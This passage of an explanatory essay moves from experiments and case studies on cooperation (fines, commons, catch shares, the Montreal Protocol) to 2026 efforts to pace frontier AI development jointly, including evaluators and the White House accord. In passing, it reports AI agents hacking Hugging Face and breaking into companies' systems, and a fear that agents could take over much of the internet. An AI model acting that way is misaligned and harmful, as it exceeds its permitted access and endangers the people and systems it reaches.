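| Fines, but no discussion | 37% | 9% |
| One discussion | 55% | 55% |
| A discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| One discussion, with fines set by the researchers | 85% | 67% |
| One discussion, with fines the group chose | 93% | 90% |

Without discussion, people imposed so many fines that they ended up worse off than with no fines at all. Groups that designed their own penalties rarely needed them. Only a few groups played under each set of rules, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 9% and 90% is unlikely to be due to chance. Discussion alone also worked, which is hard to explain with the standard theory because nothing stopped people from breaking their promises.

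### How large the danger has to be

*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the threat of disaster makes people cooperate. Six students each started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account held less than €120 at the end, everyone risked losing whatever they had kept.

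| Risk of losing everything | Each keeps if all give €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups facing a 10% risk were right to keep their money. At a 90% risk, everyone did far better if the group succeeded, yet half the groups failed, most narrowly. Members of these groups were in an assurance game, because nobody could reach €120 alone.

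Knowing where the danger begins also helps people avoid it. In *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that groups usually raised enough to prevent a catastrophe when they knew the exact amount needed, but nearly always fell short when they knew only a range. Uncertainty about the catastrophe's severity mattered much less.

### Commons that lasted

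Some villages have shared land and water for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared successes and failures in managing such shared resources. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbade residents to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. The official who fined offenders kept half of each fine, which gave him a good reason to enforce the rule.

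In Alanya, on the Turkish coast, about 100 fishers had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. Over roughly ten years of trial and error, they drew up a list of sites and agreed to draw lots for them each September. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day. This gives everyone a turn at the good sites. Cheats are easy to catch because the fisher assigned to a site will arrive and find someone else there.

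Bodrum, further west along the same coast, had no such arrangement. Trawlers and other newcomers kept arriving, and the fishers, who belonged to groups with different interests, never agreed on who could fish or how much.

Ostrom identified eight features that the lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties match what they take.
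3. Most users can help change the rules.
4. The monitors are users or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences.
6. People can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government lets users organise.
8. In large systems, small groups run their own affairs within bigger ones.

None of the clear failures had more than three of these features. Ostrom picked her cases from existing studies, so they weren't a random sample. Villagers who already get on well may also find it easier both to make good rules and to look after their pasture. But Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* and found that the evidence generally supported her list.

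The states that fish mackerel have some of these features, such as yearly meetings and reported catches, which give them most of what they need to detect overfishing. But they have little power to stop it, partly because no court can impose a division of the stock on them.

### Changing payoffs and slowing the loop

Taxes and liability make a harmful choice less profitable, as the automation tax does in the layoff model. Ownership can do the same. Under *catch shares*, each fisher holds a right to a fixed percentage of the yearly catch, which becomes more valuable as the stock recovers. *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (Costello, Gaines and Lynham, 2008) examined 11,135 fisheries. By 2003, about 14% of those with catch shares had collapsed, compared with 28% of the rest. Countries that adopt catch shares may also manage their fisheries better in other ways, though the researchers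 tried to allow for this.

Monitoring and treaties can change behaviour without changing the payoffs in any single round. Monitoring lets people retaliate sooner, which makes repeated cooperation easier. A treaty can change what each party expects the others to do.

Other remedies reduce the loop gain. If a railway has enough cash to keep running its full timetable after losing passengers, it avoids the cuts that would drive more away. Stock exchanges use *circuit breakers*, which halt trading after a large fall to give investors time to think. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened on four days in March 2020. The market eventually recovered, although government and central bank support probably contributed more to the recovery than the pauses did.

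A badly designed safeguard can strengthen the feedback loop it is meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused stock trading when the market fell 5% and closed it for the day when the fall reached 7%. Investors who saw prices nearing a limit had a reason to sell before they lost the chance. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators dropped the rule.

### The Montreal Protocol

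Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, useful chemicals in fridges and spray cans, but they damaged the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Each country got the full benefit of using them, while the damage spread across the world. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, and every country eventually joined.

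The protocol also restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Members stopped buying CFCs from them, then stopped selling CFCs to them, and restricted imports of products that contained CFCs, such as fridges. Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these measures made countries that would have wanted to stay out want to join if enough others had.

A simplified example shows how. Suppose joining costs a country 1 more than it gains from its own cuts in CFCs. Trading with every other country is worth 4, but members trade only with members and outsiders only with outsiders. If a share k of countries has joined, a member's trade is worth 4k and an outsider's is worth 4(1 − k). Joining therefore brings a country

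4k − 4(1 − k) − 1 = 8k − 5.

| Share of countries that have joined | Gain from joining without trade measures | Gain from joining with them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1 | −3.4 |
| 50% | −1 | −1 |
| 67% | −1 | 0.3 |
| 90% | −1 | 2.2 |

Without trade measures, each country does better by staying out, whatever the others do. With them, there is a tipping point at 62.5% membership, and every country that joins after that makes membership more attractive to the rest. Below that point, trade measures make joining even less attractive, because the first members cut themselves off from trade with most of the world. The real protocol dealt with this by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's use, had ratified it, so a country could sign without worrying that it would be left almost alone.

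The threat was also believable. Punishing an outsider usually hurts the punisher too, which tempts it not to follow through. But members had their own reason to enforce the ban, because if they had kept buying from outsiders, CFC factories could have moved to those countries.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, which kept costs down.

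The Montreal Protocol has worked very well. The World Meteorological Organization's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022) projects that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Air measurements can reveal violations that factories hide from inspectors. In 2018, scientists measuring the air noticed that emissions of one banned CFC had started rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

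The Montreal Protocol was an easier case than it looks, though. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein (2007) cites an American government estimate that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion for a cost of $21 billion. Even if the country had cut CFCs alone, its benefits would have been $1,373 billion, mostly from preventing skin cancer. So the United States, the biggest user of CFCs, wasn't trapped, and had good reason to act first and then press other countries to follow.

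### Joint attempts to slow AI

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic became the first leading AI developer to call explicitly for a way to pause AI jointly, according to Axios. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, the company's head of research on AI's effects, wrote that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. They wanted developers and governments to have a way to slow down together if needed.

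Employees across the industry followed with the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in late July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" that would make a slowdown possible, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's, while SpaceX's AI company, xAI, was conspicuously missing.

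The petition mainly affects expectations. When senior people at several companies sign the same statement, each company finds it harder to believe that its rivals would never slow down. But signing is easy, and a company that intends to race anyway can still ask for a plan that may never take effect. The petition doesn't commit anyone to anything or make racing less profitable.

In September, Amodei (2026) made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that a more capable version of the agents that hacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. In 2023, he had thought a pause made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much from the models of the time about controlling later ones. He now believed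 that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety research.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, including China.

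Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also backed the essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

Evaluators address the secrecy that makes repeated cooperation difficult, but only if rival companies learn and trust the evaluators' findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't veto reports by the staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, but can require narrow redactions.

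The limits in the plan's middle step matter more because they could remove the advantage of going faster. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei's argument that regulation is the most effective method because it also covers companies "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A law could also cover new companies, which a promise among today's leaders could not. American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies may need permission even for a voluntary deal. In November, Amodei said a law should include risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

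### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and make a committee of independent board members responsible for ensuring that problems get fixed.

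On 3 December, the companies and the government set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

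These checks could prevent some accidents, and they might show that a company's monitoring doesn't work. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company can go. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements. The auditors report to the company's own board, according to the wording quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. One AI company may never see what another's auditor found, whereas a fisher in Alanya can see for himself whether someone has taken his fishing spot.

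| Attempt | What it could change | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's call in June | Beliefs about whether a leading company would accept a joint pause | The rewards for racing |
| The July petition | Beliefs across several companies, and later the tools for checking a deal | The rewards for racing, until governments act |
| Amodei's plan | Monitoring now, and the rewards for racing if governments pass a law | China's incentives, unless it joins |
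| The White House accord | Monitoring inside six companies | The rewards for racing, and companies that didn't sign |

Past investment is another obstacle that none of these attempts removes. Companies and investors have already spent enormous sums on data centres, which earn less if their owners have to wait to use them.

### Can anyone check?

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares Amodei's plan with Cold War treaties. In 1963, America, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, because they couldn't reliably detect underground tests from a distance. Later talks limited missiles that satellites could count. Amodei suggests a similar limit on how fast AI improves itself, but from the outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much like one where it is answering users' questions.

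This objection is strong against a treaty that relies on watching from a distance, but weaker against embedded evaluators, who can look at what the computers are doing. The main difficulty is getting evaluators into every company that matters, including those in China. Governments could also limit things that are easier to count, such as chips, but Amodei accepts that companies may find ways around this.

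Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators will have much effect even inside a willing company. Amodei compares them with the supervisors inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks listen to supervisors because governments can punish the banks. The laboratory results partly support him. People who had talked kept many of their promises without fines, but they did much better with penalties they had chosen themselves. The AI companies have agreed to have monitors but haven't agreed on a penalty for ignoring them.

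The evaluators may not be fully independent either. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A contract that large would give Accenture a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic, although Accenture also has a reputation to protect.

### Rivals abroad

Within days of Amodei's essay, Trump called fears about AI a hoax and said that whoever wins AI wins. The blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes China's state-run Global Times, which described the plan as an attempt to hold back the country's AI and preserve American dominance.

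The newspaper had a point, because Amodei wants to slow American companies while keeping advanced chips from China and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. This might protect the American lead, but it gives China little reason to cooperate. The New Indian Express applies Roussel and colleagues' model to a leader that pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it, and argues that in this model the laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. If so, telling China about dangerous accidents could do more good than another export ban. The two governments have taken a small step in that direction by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

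In September, Chinese models that anyone can download were only about four months behind the best American ones, according to reporting cited by Doctorow (below). Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for further AI research. One such wait is shorter than the American lead, but the wait would apply to every new model, so over time it could use up the lead. However, some Chinese companies learn from American models, so slowing American development might also slow Chinese development.

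Trade measures could give countries outside an agreement a reason to join, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU. These countries would let companies sell AI in their combined markets only if the companies tested it before release and allowed independent audits. Companies that need those customers would have to comply even if their own governments did nothing.

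Fridge makers wanted to sell fridges, but an AI developer may want a decisive advantage more than it wants foreign customers. It could also keep its most dangerous models for its own research instead of selling them. Market rules would therefore work better against ordinary commercial racing than against a government that expects the winner to take everything.

### Would a slowdown protect the largest companies?

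In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, Doctorow (2026) argues that AI companies want a slowdown for their own benefit. Customers can easily switch chatbots, so every company has to keep spending on better models just to keep its customers. The companies would like to agree to stop, but that would break competition law, and users could turn to free Chinese models instead. Doctorow argues that frightening the government about superintelligence could solve both problems if the government then allowed the companies to stop competing and banned the Chinese models.

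On this view, the companies are stuck in a lose-lose race, but their customers benefit, as shoppers do in a price war. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also regard the industry's request for an exemption from competition law as a ruse. The American Conservative adds that expensive rules would hurt new companies most, because large ones can afford lawyers and auditors more easily.

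Doctorow is least convincing when he dismisses the danger. He calls AI a "word-guessing program", but OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies' systems two months earlier. He is more convincing about the companies' motives, and he can be right about them even if the danger is real. Competition between AI companies lowers prices for their customers and may also increase the risk to everyone else. A slowdown can reduce that risk and still make the companies richer at their customers' expense.

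How much customers lose depends on what the companies have to stop doing. Under the 90-day wait, for example, developers could still undercut one another's prices. A ban on free Chinese models would take away the cheapest alternative, whether or not the models were dangerous. Financial Express argues that caution stops being a competitive disadvantage if every developer has to meet the same safety conditions, although it also raises concerns about the cost to small companies. Rules could apply only to the most capable models, and a public body could set them instead of the companies.
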